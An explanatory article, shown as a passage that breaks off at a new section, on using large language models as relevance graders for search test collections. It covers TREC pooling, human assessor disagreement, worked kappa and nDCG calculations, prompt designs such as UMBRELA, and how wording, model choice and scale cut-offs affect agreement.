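# Using large language models as relevance annotators: prompts, panels of graders, rationales and agreement with human assessors

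## Relevance labels, human disagreement and the measures of agreement

Relevance assessment means judging how well a document answers a search query. The resulting grades, called relevance labels, are either yes/no or numbers on a short scale such as 0 to 3, and researchers use them to compare search systems. People did this work for most of the field's history, but large language models now do a growing part of it. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) report in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* that Microsoft's Bing has used these models, together with expert human labellers, for most of its offline measurements since late 2022.

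An LLM grader is a large language model together with the prompt that makes it assign labels. Researchers usually check a grader by comparing its labels with those of human assessors. This comparison is hard to interpret because two careful people who judge the same query and document (together, a pair) often give different labels, and because the same table of labels can show good or poor agreement depending on the statistic used.

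### Test collections and pooling

To compare two search systems fairly, researchers run both on a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of queries (often called topics), and relevance labels for documents on those queries. The design goes back to the Cranfield experiments of the 1960s. Once the labels exist, anyone can score a new system without asking people for more. A run is the set of ranked lists that one system returns for all the queries, and researchers score it by looking up the labels of the documents on each list. The best-known collections come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards institute NIST organises.

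Cranfield's collection was small enough for its makers to judge every document against every query, according to Stanford NLP's *Assessing relevance*. Modern collections are too large for this. TREC-8, from 1999, has about 525,000 documents and 50 topics, which makes some 26 million pairs. Assessors therefore judge only a pool, which the organisers build by merging the top k documents from each of many runs and removing duplicates. For TREC-8 they took the top 100 from 71 runs, which came to 86,830 judgments by NIST's count, a third of one percent of all pairs. Even so, according to *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023), the judging took more than 700 assessor hours, or roughly half a minute per document, and cost about 15,000 US dollars.

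TREC evaluations count documents outside the pool as irrelevant (NIST, *Data*, 2000). A new kind of system might therefore get no credit for finding relevant documents that no pooled run retrieved. This hardly happens on TREC-8. NIST researchers took five runs from 2021, three of them from modern neural models, added some old runs that the original pool had left out, and had assessors judge 3,842 further documents. Only 158 were relevant, and the ranking of systems barely changed. The problem is worse in bigger collections. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) notes that NIST discourages use of the TREC 2021 Deep Learning collection because its corpus had grown so much that the pool no longer gave new systems a fair test.

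Experiments with LLM graders often use an earlier collection from the same series, TREC Deep Learning 2019. Participants received 200 queries, and NIST chose 43 for judging to fit the budget and make the collection reusable, according to the *Overview of the TREC 2019 deep learning track* (2020). Assessors graded on a four-point scale, and a classifier suggested candidates beyond the pool. For the passage task, which ranks short extracts instead of whole documents, *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026) counts 9,260 graded passages, or about 215 per query, from a corpus of 8.8 million.

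### Assessors and gold labels

*Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) notes that most NIST assessors have been retired intelligence analysts, who spent their careers reading documents and drawing conclusions from them. In the classic TREC set-up, the assessor writes the topic and then judges every document in its pool, so the labels for a topic are one person's opinion. NIST asks the assessor to imagine writing a report on the topic and to judge a document relevant if the report would use any information from it, however little.

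Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, became an alternative around 2010. They are cheaper but, as Faggioli and colleagues note, usually less reliable, so the people who hire them add controls such as combining several workers' labels.

A gold label comes from the person who had the information need, or from the closest available substitute. Thomas and colleagues prefer a searcher who typed the query out of a real need and then gives careful feedback on the results. A TREC assessor who invented the topic also meets their definition, though that need is simulated. Anyone else is a third party guessing what the searcher wanted. Where a third party's label differs from gold, Thomas and colleagues count it as an error, whether it came from a person or a machine. Their example is navigational queries, where the searcher only wants to reach a particular site. Assessors who do not recognise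 such queries will fail to reward that site, and collecting more labels from the same assessors does not help because they all make the same mistake.

By this standard, the Deep Learning 2019 labels are a substitute for the searcher's own judgments. The queries came from Bing's logs, so the NIST assessors had not written them and had to guess the intent from a few words. A model that disagrees with one of these labels may be wrong, or it may have guessed the intent better than the assessor did.

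### Cohen's kappa, worked through

Suppose human assessors and a model each label the same 200 pairs as relevant or not relevant. The humans label 60 pairs as relevant and the model labels 90, including 50 of the humans' 60.

| | Model: relevant | Model: not relevant | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans: relevant | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| Humans: not relevant | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Total | 90 | 110 | 200 |

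They agree on 50 + 100 pairs out of 200, so raw agreement is 0.75. Some of that would happen by luck. If the model kept its 45% share of "relevant" labels but handed them out at random, both sides would say "relevant" on 0.30 × 0.45 = 0.135 of the pairs and "not relevant" on 0.70 × 0.55 = 0.385. Chance agreement is the sum, 0.52. Cohen's kappa is the part of the possible improvement over chance that the two labellers achieve:

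kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For this table, kappa is (0.75 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.48. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and worse-than-chance agreement gives a negative value. A variant pools the two labellers' shares before computing chance agreement, which gives 0.47 here. Stanford NLP prefers this variant because it is more conservative.

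Rules of thumb conflict on whether an agreement score of 0.48 is good. Stanford NLP's page treats anything below 0.67 as a dubious basis for an evaluation, while another widely used scheme calls 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate". Both rest mostly on convention, and it is more useful to compare the score with the agreement between two people on the same material.

Kappa also doesn't show the direction of the errors. If the human labels are the standard, 50 of the 90 pairs the model labeled relevant were correct, so its precision for the "relevant" class is 0.56. It found 50 of the 60 relevant pairs, so its recall is 0.83. The model wrongly accepted 40 pairs and missed only 10, so most of its errors are overrating, which means giving a pair a higher label than the human assessor gave. A second model could reach a similar kappa by underrating. Older studies often report overlap instead, which is the number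 of pairs that both sides call relevant divided by the number that at least one side does. Here it is 50 / 100, or 0.50.

A less obvious problem is that kappa depends on how common relevant documents are in the sample. If the model still finds 50 of the 60 relevant pairs and still wrongly accepts two in seven of the irrelevant ones, but those 60 are among 2,000 pairs instead of 200, raw agreement falls only to 0.72, while kappa falls to 0.10.

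In TREC-Robust 2004, a collection of 250 topics, irrelevant labels outnumber relevant ones by about 17 to 1. For their first experiments on it, Thomas and colleagues drew 1,000 pairs from each of three grades and then merged "relevant" and "highly relevant" into one class, so two thirds of their sample was relevant. This is a sensible way to get enough relevant pairs to study, but a kappa from such a sample does not apply to the whole pool, where relevant pairs are much rarer.

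### Measures for graded labels and for rankings

Plain kappa counts all disagreements equally, so on a scale of 0 to 3, a 2 in place of a 3 counts as much as a 0 in place of a 3. Quadratic weighted kappa weights each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a two-grade difference counts four times as much as a one-grade difference. It equals 1 minus the ratio of two averages. The numerator is the average squared difference between the human and model labels for the same item, and the denominator is the average squared difference when every human label is paired with every model label.

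If a human grades five query-document pairs 0, 0, 1, 2, 3 and a model grades them 0, 1, 1, 3, 3, the squared gaps are 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, which average 0.4. Across all 25 combinations of a human grade and a model grade, the average squared gap is 2.96, so quadratic weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4/2.96, or 0.86. Plain kappa on the same five pairs is 0.47. Both values are correct, but comparing a weighted kappa from one study with a plain kappa from another is misleading.

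The choice of measure matters as much with human raters. *BLUEPRINT Rebuilding a Legacy* (2026), which studies search over engineering drawings and documents, had one expert and two trained raters grade items from 0 to 2. Two of the three pairs of raters agreed on nearly the same share of their shared items, 76.7% and 77.2%, but their unweighted kappas were 0.51 and 0.36, and their quadratically weighted kappas were 0.69 and 0.49.

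Mean absolute error is the average size of the gap between the model's grade and the human's. For the five pairs above it is 2/5, or 0.4 of a grade. Mean signed error is the average of the model's grade minus the human's, and here it is +0.4 because both misses were too high. If the model had graded the fourth pair 1 instead of 3, the mean absolute error would still be 0.4, but the mean signed error would be zero. A mean signed error well above zero is the clearest sign of overrating. On yes/no labels scored 1 and 0, the mean absolute error is the share of pairs on which the model and human disagree. For the 200 pairs it is 0.25, and the mean signed error is +0.15.

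The remaining measures concern search systems. Normalised discounted cumulative gain, or nDCG, scores one ranked list against the labels. Each document contributes its grade divided by log₂(rank + 1), so lower positions count for less, and the total is then divided by the total for the best possible ordering. The usual version, nDCG@10, covers the top ten documents. Suppose a system's top three documents have grades 3, 0 and 2, and no other document has a grade above 0. The list's total is 3/1 + 0/1.58 + 2/2 = 4. The total for the ideal order, 3, 2, 0, is 4.26, so nDCG@3 is 0.94. If a different assessor had graded the third document 0, the same list would score 1.

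Kendall's tau compares two rankings of the same items. It is the number of item pairs that appear in the same order in both rankings minus the number that appear in opposite orders, all divided by the total number of pairs. If one set of labels produces the system ranking A, B, C, D and another produces A, C, B, D, then five of the six pairs match and one is reversed, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Swapping the two worst systems lowers tau by as much as swapping the two best, which is a weakness if the purpose is to identify the best system.

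### How far people agree with one another

The figures on human agreement that researchers studying LLM graders most need come from experiments in which people re-judged TREC documents. Cormack, Palmer and Clarke (1998), in *Efficient Construction of Large Test Collections*, had a second group of trained assessors label TREC documents again, and Thomas and colleagues computed kappa from their data. Damessie, Nghiem and colleagues (2017), in *Gauging the Quality of Relevance Assessments using Inter-Rater Agreement*, had crowd workers and people in a controlled laboratory re-judge 120 documents from TREC-Robust. *NormasTCU* (2026) is a more recent collection in Brazilian Portuguese, with labels from four annotators on a three-grade scale.

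| Who judged | Labels | Agreement | Study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two groups of trained assessors | Yes/no | Kappa 0.52 | Cormack and colleagues, computed by Thomas and colleagues |
| Crowd workers | TREC-Robust documents | Kappa 0.24 to 0.52 | Damessie and colleagues |
| Workers in a controlled lab | TREC-Robust documents | Kappa 0.58 | Damessie and colleagues |
| Four annotators, pair by pair | Three grades | Quadratic kappa 0.55 to 0.73 | *NormasTCU* |

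A model that reaches a kappa of 0.5 against TREC labels on similar material therefore agrees with them about as well as a second trained person would. Agreement varies widely even within one kind of labeller. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) cites a re-annotation study in which kappa ranged from 0.34 to 0.85 depending on how the annotation was set up. Thomas and colleagues cite a study in which assessors who saw a document a second time repeated their first label only 52% of the time.

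Stanford NLP's page gives 0.67 to 0.8 as the normal range of agreement at TREC, which is higher than every plain kappa in the table. The detailed data support the lower values. For TREC-4, two more assessors re-judged up to 200 relevant and 200 irrelevant documents for each topic. Their overlap with the original assessor on that sample was 0.42 and 0.49. But *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) notes that the sample held 91% of the relevant documents and only 14% of the irrelevant ones, and estimates overlap of 0.30 and 0.35 for the full pool. Applying the kappa formula to the paper's topic-averaged tables gives about 0.44 and 0.43.

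Test collections can still be useful for comparing systems despite this disagreement, because changing the assessors tends to have little effect on how the systems rank. Ellen Voorhees of NIST tested this on the same TREC-4 judgments, which came from 14 assessors in all. Voorhees combined labels from different assessors into many alternative label sets for 48 topics, ranked 33 runs under each set by mean average precision (a score that rewards placing relevant documents early), and correlated the rankings. The mean tau was 0.938, which means that about 16 of the 528 pairs of runs were in opposite order between two rankings, on average. NIST's *Consistency*, a slide on the experiment, lists similar results for other query sets, evaluation measures and types of assessor.

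The likely reason is that one assessor's strictness or leniency shifts the scores of all systems together, and individual quirks average out over dozens of topics. Absolute scores can change considerably while the ranking of systems stays the same. This is why researchers accept labels from a single person per topic and treat a tau of 0.94 as a rough ceiling for any substitute labeller, human or machine.

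The protection works only when disagreement has little to do with which system retrieved the document. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* cites a failure at TREC's Legal Track, where correcting assessors' errors changed relative scores a lot. It also cites a simulation by Carterette and Soboroff in which conservative assessors left the ranking of systems stable, but liberal assessors, who accept too much, as the model in the 200-pair example does, disrupted it.

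### The 2025 re-annotation of TREC Deep Learning 2019

Voorhees's result comes from long news articles, yes/no labels, and topics with a written description of what the searcher wants. Parry and colleagues asked whether it still holds on Deep Learning 2019, which has short passages, four relevance grades, and queries without descriptions.

The study used all 43 topics, with the NIST labels as those of the primary assessor. Eight academics who work on search acted as new annotators, two to a topic. They re-judged every passage that NIST had graded 1 or higher, plus 100 passages per annotator from those that NIST had graded 0. Each annotator judged an average of 1,125 pairs. They had the original grade descriptions and a controlled search engine for reading up on a topic, but could not see the NIST grades.

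Agreement between the NIST labels and the new ones was low, with kappa across the four groups of topics ranging from 0.11 to 0.19 on four grades and from 0.28 to 0.31 after binarising. The two new annotators agreed better with each other, at 0.19 to 0.27 on four grades and 0.34 to 0.47 after binarising. The gap suggests that part of the disagreement comes from the circumstances of the judging, such as who the annotators are and what they know, and not from the passages alone. The new annotators tended to give lower grades than NIST, turning 2s into 1s and 1s into 0s. But they gave a higher grade, mostly a 1, to 13% of the 800 passages that NIST had called irrelevant.

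These figures provide human baselines for interpreting a model's score. A kappa of 0.3 is roughly what a competent new human annotator achieves on binarised Deep Learning 2019 labels, at least on a sample drawn like this one, while the same score on the older TREC documents would be comparable to that of crowd workers.

Much of the disagreement came from the queries. "Dog day afternoon meaning" could be about the phrase or the film. For "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy", one annotator imagined a patient's sibling who wants to know what to expect, and another imagined someone with medical knowledge who needs only the link between the two conditions. Agreement among the three assessors on that query was 0.06 by Fleiss' kappa, the version for more than two labellers. Parry and colleagues then wrote fixed descriptions of the information need behind each of three queries and had annotators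 judge again. Agreement still varied more with the query than with the description. They concluded that ambiguous query wording is the largest factor, though three queries are thin support for that conclusion.

The ranking of systems stayed mostly the same. Tau between the original ranking and rankings from the new annotators' labels averaged 0.879, and 0.897 when the label sets mixed new and original judgments. About 6 in 100 pairs of systems traded places, against 3 in 100 for Voorhees's 0.938. Parry and colleagues list Voorhees's figure as 0.890, which would make the two studies about equal. Systems that rank by simple word matching mostly kept their places, while rankers built on large language models, or trained to imitate them, moved the most. Some that used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a word-matching search fell significantly.

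Parry and colleagues also ranked the judged passages by the new annotators' grades and scored that ranking against the NIST labels. Averaging the two annotators' grades gave an nDCG@10 of 0.81 ± 0.05, while the best automatic systems already scored 0.78 to 0.80. A system that scored well above 0.81 would be predicting one NIST assessor's reading of 43 short queries better than other informed people can. Parry and colleagues suspect that such a score would reflect overfitting to those labels more than better search.

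## Writing the instructions for a single grader

A single LLM grader usually judges one query-document pair per call. Its prompt is a fixed template with slots for the query and the document. The rest of the template is a design choice. Two templates recur in the research. Thomas and colleagues tested one on TREC documents, drawing on their experience at Bing. In *UMBRELA*, Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the Bing grader as an open-source toolkit of the same name, because Thomas and colleagues had not released reusable software.

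### The parts of the prompt

| Part | Thomas and colleagues, for web pages | UMBRELA, for short passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Role | Optional: a search quality rater | None |
| Scale | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 |
| Query | Always present | Always present |
| Information need | Optional: TREC's description and narrative | None |
| Document | Text of the page | Text of the passage |
| Steps | Consider the intent, optionally score two aspects, decide on a final score | The same, with the two aspects always listed |
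| Output | Scores in JSON, a machine-readable format, without reasoning | The final score alone, without reasoning |

Thomas and colleagues used the role sentence as shorthand for Google's guidelines for its human raters and the public discussion of those guidelines.

Their template defines the scale using TREC's instruction to imagine writing a report. A page gets 1 if the report would use any of its information, 2 if the page is mainly about the topic or contains vital information, and 0 otherwise. UMBRELA uses the four Deep Learning grades: 0 for a passage that has nothing to do with the query, 1 for one that seems related but does not answer it, 2 for one with some answer that may be unclear or buried, and 3 for one dedicated to the query that contains the exact answer. A second paragraph defines the grades again in terms of the topic, and gives a 3 to a passage that "only and entirely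 refers to the topic". The two sets can conflict, because a passage that is entirely about the topic but never answers the question gets a 1 under the first set and a 3 under the second.

TREC's older collections supply a description and a narrative with each query. For "hubble telescope achievements", the description restates the query in a sentence, and the narrative excludes pages that cover only the telescope's shortcomings and repairs. The Thomas template has optional slots for both. UMBRELA has neither slot because the Deep Learning queries came without descriptions or narratives. Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues still call their prompt a "DNA" prompt, after description, narrative and aspects, though it keeps only the aspects.

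In the Thomas template, the model scores two aspects of the page, topicality (how well it matches the likely intent, M) and trust (how trustworthy it is, T), and then gives an overall score (O). A language model generates each part of its output based on what came before, so the overall score can draw on M and T. UMBRELA lists the same steps but requests only the final score, so the model can't write down M and T first unless it reasons before it answers.

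The output format matters because a program has to read the label. Thomas and colleagues could not parse 90 of 96,000 responses and dropped them. Small models can produce unreadable responses more often. The parser in Farzi and Dietz (2025), *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, had several fallbacks but still found no readable score in 1.6% to 1.9% of the responses from Llama-3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. It recorded those responses as 0, so formatting failures counted as judgments of irrelevance.

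### The 32-prompt experiment

Thomas and colleagues made five parts of their template optional: the role, the description, the narrative, the aspects, and an instruction to imitate several judges. Switching each one on or off gives 32 prompts. They ran all 32 on the balanced sample of 3,000 TREC-Robust pairs, using an in-house version of GPT-4 at temperature zero, which makes a model pick its most likely output. They then binarised the labels and used kappa to measure agreement with TREC's.

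Averaged over all settings of the other features, the aspects raised kappa by 0.21, the narrative by 0.06 and the description by 0.01. The role sentence lowered it by 0.04, which Thomas and colleagues had not expected. The best prompt had the description, narrative and aspects and no role, and it reached 0.64. The eight prompts with neither a role nor simulated judges show how the other features combine:

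| Information need in the prompt | Kappa without aspects | Kappa with aspects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Query only | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| Query and description | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| Query and narrative | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| Query, description and narrative | 0.37 | 0.64 |

The aspects add at least 0.22 in every row. The narrative makes almost no difference without them and adds 0.02 to 0.05 with them. Thomas and colleagues suspect that the aspects help mainly by making the model work step by step, and that the choice of topicality and trust matters less. The prompt defined neither term. The experiment tried no other pair of aspects, so it can't confirm this explanation.

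All of these scores belong to a 2023 model. Keller, Fröbe and colleagues (2026), in *Formalized Information Needs Improve Large-Language-Model Relevance Judgments*, ran the best prompt on the same 3,000 pairs with eleven open models. Nine of them matched or beat 0.64, and the top score was 0.80. The worst model scored 0.24, but it also produced 1,515 unreadable responses, about half the total. (Keller and colleagues call the original model GPT-4.1, while the 2024 paper describes an in-house GPT-4.)

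### Rewording the same instructions

Thomas and colleagues then reworded the scale definitions and steps of their best prompt in 42 ways, keeping the meaning. Mean kappa on the same 3,000 pairs ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. One version at the top of the range defines the grades as "no match", "some match" and "great match". Length had no consistent effect, and it is hard to tell from the wording which versions would do well.

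That spread is as large as the effect of the aspects, which was the biggest in the experiment. Rewording a prompt can therefore change its score a lot, so a fair comparison of two designs needs several wordings of each. The 32-prompt experiment doesn't meet this standard because it used only one wording for each feature. The confidence intervals of ±0.005 on its average effects reflect only the choice of documents. The −0.04 for the role applies to the one sentence tested, and a different role sentence might well have helped. The effect of the aspects is easier to believe because it is so much larger. A team that has some human labels can try several wordings on them and keep the best.

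Rewordings of one prompt still share a design. In *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025) instead collected prompts from independent writers. They gave the same guidelines to fifteen people who had published on search and to fifteen language models. Each wrote three prompts: one for yes/no labels, one for grades from 0 to 3, and one for choosing the better of two passages. After discarding unusable work, the researchers had 24 prompts for each task, half of them written by people. They ran these with GPT-4o and two small open models on the Deep Learning collections for 2020 and 2021.

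For yes/no labels from GPT-4o, kappa averaged 0.43 with the model-written prompts (standard deviation about 0.05) and 0.27 with the human-written prompts (standard deviation about 0.31). The large spread among the human-written prompts suggests that some of them failed outright. On the four-grade scale, both groups averaged 0.215 with GPT-4o and varied little. Arabzadeh and Clarke's table shows higher variance for yes/no labels than for graded labels in five of the six comparisons, yet they conclude that graded labels are highly sensitive to the prompt and that yes/no labels are much less so. However, the two small models had graded kappas of about 0.10 or less, so their graded scores had little room to vary.

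UMBRELA's prompt was among the best for graded labels with all three models. Arabzadeh and Clarke think this is because it breaks relevance into aspects, which would fit the Thomas result. They also found that the model-written prompts used a narrower vocabulary and produced labels that agreed more with one another. A robustness test in which a language model writes all the paraphrases may therefore understate how much wording matters.

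### Why wording changes the labels

Two studies from 2026 found that LLM judges outside search are still sensitive to prompt wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges from six providers on 880 items, each under two instructions that asked for the same thing in different words. Compared with repeating an identical prompt, rewording reduced the judges' self-agreement on all four tasks, and the task with ordered grades was the least stable. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that kappa fell from 0.89 to 0.24 under prompt variation, while the comparable loss in studies of human annotators was 0.09 to 0.11.

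The effects can be much smaller for relevance labels. In *Should I Be Polite to My LLM Relevance Judge?*, Zhang and Li (2026) kept an UMBRELA-style scale fixed and changed only the tone of the text around it, using three wordings at each of five levels from rude to deferential. They tested eight recent models on pairs from Deep Learning 2019 and 2020. For five of the models, weighted kappa at the rudest and politest levels was within 0.02 of its value at the neutral level. DeepSeek V4 Flash gained 0.05 at both extremes. One very polite wording lowered Gemini 3.5 Flash's kappa from 0.45 to 0.27, but two other wordings with the same politeness score caused no similar drop.

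Zhang and Li argue that tone mostly changes how strict a model is. All seven models that do not reason before answering graded higher on average than the human assessors. With neutral wording, DeepSeek's average was 0.54 of a grade too high. If a new wording lowers that average by 0.2, the gap shrinks to 0.34 and kappa should rise, even if the model is no better at telling good passages from bad ones. A wording that makes the model more lenient should lower kappa. To test this, they measured the change in the gap on one half of the queries and the change in kappa on the other half. The rank correlation was −0.68, so kappa tended to fall where the gap grew.

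This complicates the advice to keep the wording with the highest score. A paraphrase may score highest only because it is about as strict as the assessors in the sample, and another could do better against more lenient assessors. Differences in strictness may also explain some of the spread among the 42 paraphrases, since those rewrote the scale definitions. Most of the effects Zhang and Li found are small, possibly because they left the definitions alone, and possibly also because their models are three years newer.

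### UMBRELA's prompt on other models

Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues ran their prompt with GPT-4o on five years of Deep Learning collections. Kappa was between 0.31 and 0.37 on four grades and between 0.42 and 0.50 after binarising. Farzi and Dietz kept the prompt and changed the model. On the 2019 collection they obtained these kappas:

| Model | Four grades | Yes/no |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o (original study) | 0.36 | 0.50 |
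| DeepSeek V3 | 0.36 | 0.52 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| FLAN-T5-large | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Farzi and Dietz conclude that the choice of model matters more than the wording of the prompt, but their evidence about wording is thin. They compared UMBRELA's prompt with one alternative, and only on Llama-3-8B. The alternative is a simpler prompt that leaves out the steps on intent and trust and has the model explain its answer first. On four grades the two prompts differed by at most 0.014, but the model scored below 0.2 with either one, so a difference would be hard to detect. On yes/no labels for the 2023 collection, UMBRELA's prompt was ahead by 0.065.

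Keller and colleagues provide better support for the same conclusion. They varied both the model and the description of the information need, and on TREC-Robust the judging model accounted for 78% of the variance in kappa. No model was best on every collection, however. With other factors held constant, Qwen3-30b scored 0.15 above gpt-oss-120b on TREC-Robust and about 0.07 below it on the two Deep Learning collections.

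The gains from newer models also look smaller on Deep Learning. With the query alone, gpt-oss-120b reached 0.41 on the four grades of the 2019 collection, compared with 0.36 for GPT-4o in 2024. The prompt has remained in use. TREC (2025) lists an entry by the coordinators of a 2025 relevance-judging task that used an UMBRELA variant with GPT-4.1, and another with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

### Describing the information need

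Deep Learning queries are difficult partly because they leave so much open to interpretation, as the human re-annotation of the 2019 collection showed. Keller and colleagues had language models write the missing descriptions and narratives, then gave these to four open models along with the query.

With the query alone, the models gave a grade of 1 or higher to 71% of the 2019 pairs, while the NIST assessors did so for 44%. When the prompt also included a description and narrative, the models' share fell to 60%, and agreement among the four models rose from 0.39 to 0.43.

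Agreement with the human assessors depended on what the writing model was given. For gpt-oss-120b on the 2019 collection, a description and narrative based on the query alone lowered kappa from 0.41 to 0.37. When the writing model was also given one relevant and one irrelevant passage, kappa rose to 0.46. This makes sense because a model given only an ambiguous query has to guess the intent, and writing the guess down makes it more specific but not more accurate. The judged passages contain information about what the assessor wanted. On TREC-Robust, where people had written full topics, gpt-oss-120b reached a kappa of 0.56 on three grades with those topics and 0.44 with the best machine-written ones.

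TREC has moved towards fuller statements of the information need. Its 2025 track on retrieval-augmented generation, in which systems search for documents and write an answer from them, used statements of two or three sentences. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) includes a grader prompt that contains this statement and a list of its sub-topics. OpenAI models drafted the lists, and people reviewed and edited them. The grade, from 0 to 4, depends on how many sub-topics the passage covers in detail.

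The prompt also instructs the model to deduct one grade for some irrelevant material and two for a lot of it. The human assessors' scale, as the overview describes it, has no such deduction. The overview's example of a grade 2 is a passage that covers one sub-topic and ends with an advertisement for an essay-writing service. A model that followed the prompt exactly would give it a 1, and its disagreement with the assessors would come from the instructions.

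### Worked examples and learned criteria

Neither the Thomas template nor UMBRELA's prompt contains a worked example (a document with its correct label). Only one of the fifteen people who wrote prompts for Arabzadeh and Clarke used any. Thomas and colleagues left examples out because TREC documents are long and even one would take a lot of space. McKechnie and colleagues later compared seven ways of choosing examples on a small Llama model. According to *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), they recommend using many examples from the same query as the document to be judged. That requires human labels for every query, which is impractical when there are many.

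Otero and Parapar (2026), in *Hybrid Pooling with LLMs via Relevance Context Learning*, assume that such labels exist. People judge the top three documents from each run, and Llama-3.1-8B labels the rest of the pool, down to rank ten. They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so the numbers are not comparable with the kappas above. On TREC-8, F1 was 0.52 without examples and 0.77 with one relevant example. Two or three relevant examples gave lower scores than one, probably because the documents are long. F1 also changed substantially for many queries when Otero and Parapar repeated the one-example test ten times on Deep Learning 2019, with a new random example each time.

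One proposal is to turn the judged documents into written criteria. A first model reads the documents that people judged for a topic, then writes instructions for judging and a short account of what makes a document relevant. A second model labels new documents with this text in its prompt and no examples. The first model writes the criteria once per topic. They are far shorter than whole documents, and people can inspect them.

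| Added to the prompt | Deep Learning 2019 | Deep Learning 2020 | TREC-8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| TREC's own narrative | n/a | n/a | 0.77 |
| All judged documents, as examples | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Criteria learned from the relevant documents | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

Examples do better on the short passages of the Deep Learning collections, and criteria do better on the long articles of TREC-8. The 8-billion-parameter model had a lot of room for improvement, so a stronger model would probably gain less from either method.

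On TREC-8 the learned criteria also beat the human-written narrative. This seems to contradict the TREC-Robust result of Keller and colleagues, even though the two collections share many topics. The amount of evidence probably explains much of the difference. Keller and colleagues showed the writing model at most five relevant and five irrelevant documents, while Otero and Parapar used every relevant document that people had found in the top three of any run, a much larger sample of the assessor's decisions.

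## Choosing the scale

Most of the graders described so far judged one document at a time on a scale of two to four points. Other formats differ in what the grader has to decide and how researchers can use the result.

| Format | What the grader decides | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes/no | Whether the document is relevant | One of two labels, with no difference between adequate and excellent |
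| Three or four grades | Which written definition fits the document | An ordered label that works directly with nDCG |
| Numeric score, such as 0 to 10 | How relevant the document is, often without a definition for each number | A finer order, but a 7 may mean different things to different models |
| Criteria | How well the document does on each of several qualities | Several grades, which a rule or another prompt merges into one label |
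| Nuggets | Which items on a list of facts or questions the document covers | A score based on the items covered |
| Preference | Which of two documents is better for the query | An order without an absolute standard |

Preference judgments have no absolute standard, so the better of two useless documents still wins the comparison. Preferences alone therefore can't show how many relevant documents a system found.

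### Definitions and cut-offs

Written definitions tie each grade to something the grader can check in the text. On the Deep Learning scale, for example, a passage gets a 2 rather than a 1 if it contains some answer to the query. A prompt that lists only the numbers leaves the threshold for a 2 up to the model.

Zhuang, Qin and colleagues (2023) give some evidence in *Beyond Yes and No* that naming the grades helps. They had a Google model re-rank the top 100 results of a word-matching search on eight datasets. Average nDCG@10 was 0.477 with yes/no answers and 0.499 with the labels "not relevant", "somewhat relevant" and "highly relevant". It was also 0.477 with a numeric scale of 0 to 2, which has three levels like the labels. But a numeric scale of 0 to 4 reached 0.502, so naming the grades isn't the only way to get the gain.

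Some measures, such as average precision, need yes/no labels, so researchers binarise the grades at a cut-off. The TREC Deep Learning passage task counts grades 2 and 3, which require some answer, as relevant. A different cut-off can change kappa considerably. The table below, from *Criteria-Based LLM Relevance Judgments* (Farzi and Dietz, 2025), covers 4,412 pairs from Deep Learning 2023 that Llama-3-8B graded.

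| | Human: 0 | Human: 1 | Human: 2 | Human: 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model: 0 | 771 | 191 | 43 | 10 |
| Model: 1 | 409 | 244 | 72 | 26 |
| Model: 2 | 692 | 682 | 596 | 243 |
| Model: 3 | 122 | 116 | 97 | 98 |

With TREC's cut-off, both sides call 1,034 pairs relevant and 1,615 not relevant, so raw agreement is 0.60. Chance agreement is 0.45, which gives a kappa of 0.27. The same calculation for the other cut-offs gives:

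| Grades that count as relevant | Raw agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| 3 only | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| No cut-off (all four grades) | 0.39 | 0.18 |

The 682 passages that the model graded 2 and the assessors graded 1 count as agreement under the first cut-off and as errors under the second. The strictest cut-off has the highest raw agreement but the lowest kappa. The model and the assessors both rarely give a 3, so at that cut-off they would agree on 83% of the pairs by chance.

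Cut-offs can also change how graders compare with each other. *Best in Tau@LLMJudge* (Farzi and Dietz, 2024) lists results from LLMJudge, a 2024 contest in which teams predicted labels for these pairs. Three of the strongest entries had a kappa of about 0.42 when grades 1 to 3 counted as relevant, but their kappas ranged from 0.37 to 0.43 with TREC's cut-off.

A grader that answers yes or no applies its own cut-off for relevance, which may not match TREC's. Faggioli and colleagues compared yes/no answers from GPT-3.5 with binarised human grades on Deep Learning 2021 and found a kappa of 0.26. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) reports lower kappa on graded labels than on yes/no labels. However, it also reports less overrating when researchers binarised a model's grades than when the model answered yes or no directly. This is a reason to collect grades even if the evaluation needs only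 yes/no labels. Grades also let researchers move the cut-off later.

### The 2025 comparison of judgment methods

*Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (Arabzadeh and Clarke, 2025) compares five approaches on the 2019, 2020 and 2021 Deep Learning collections and on ANTIQUE, a set of open-ended questions from Yahoo Answers. The results below are for GPT-4o at temperature zero.

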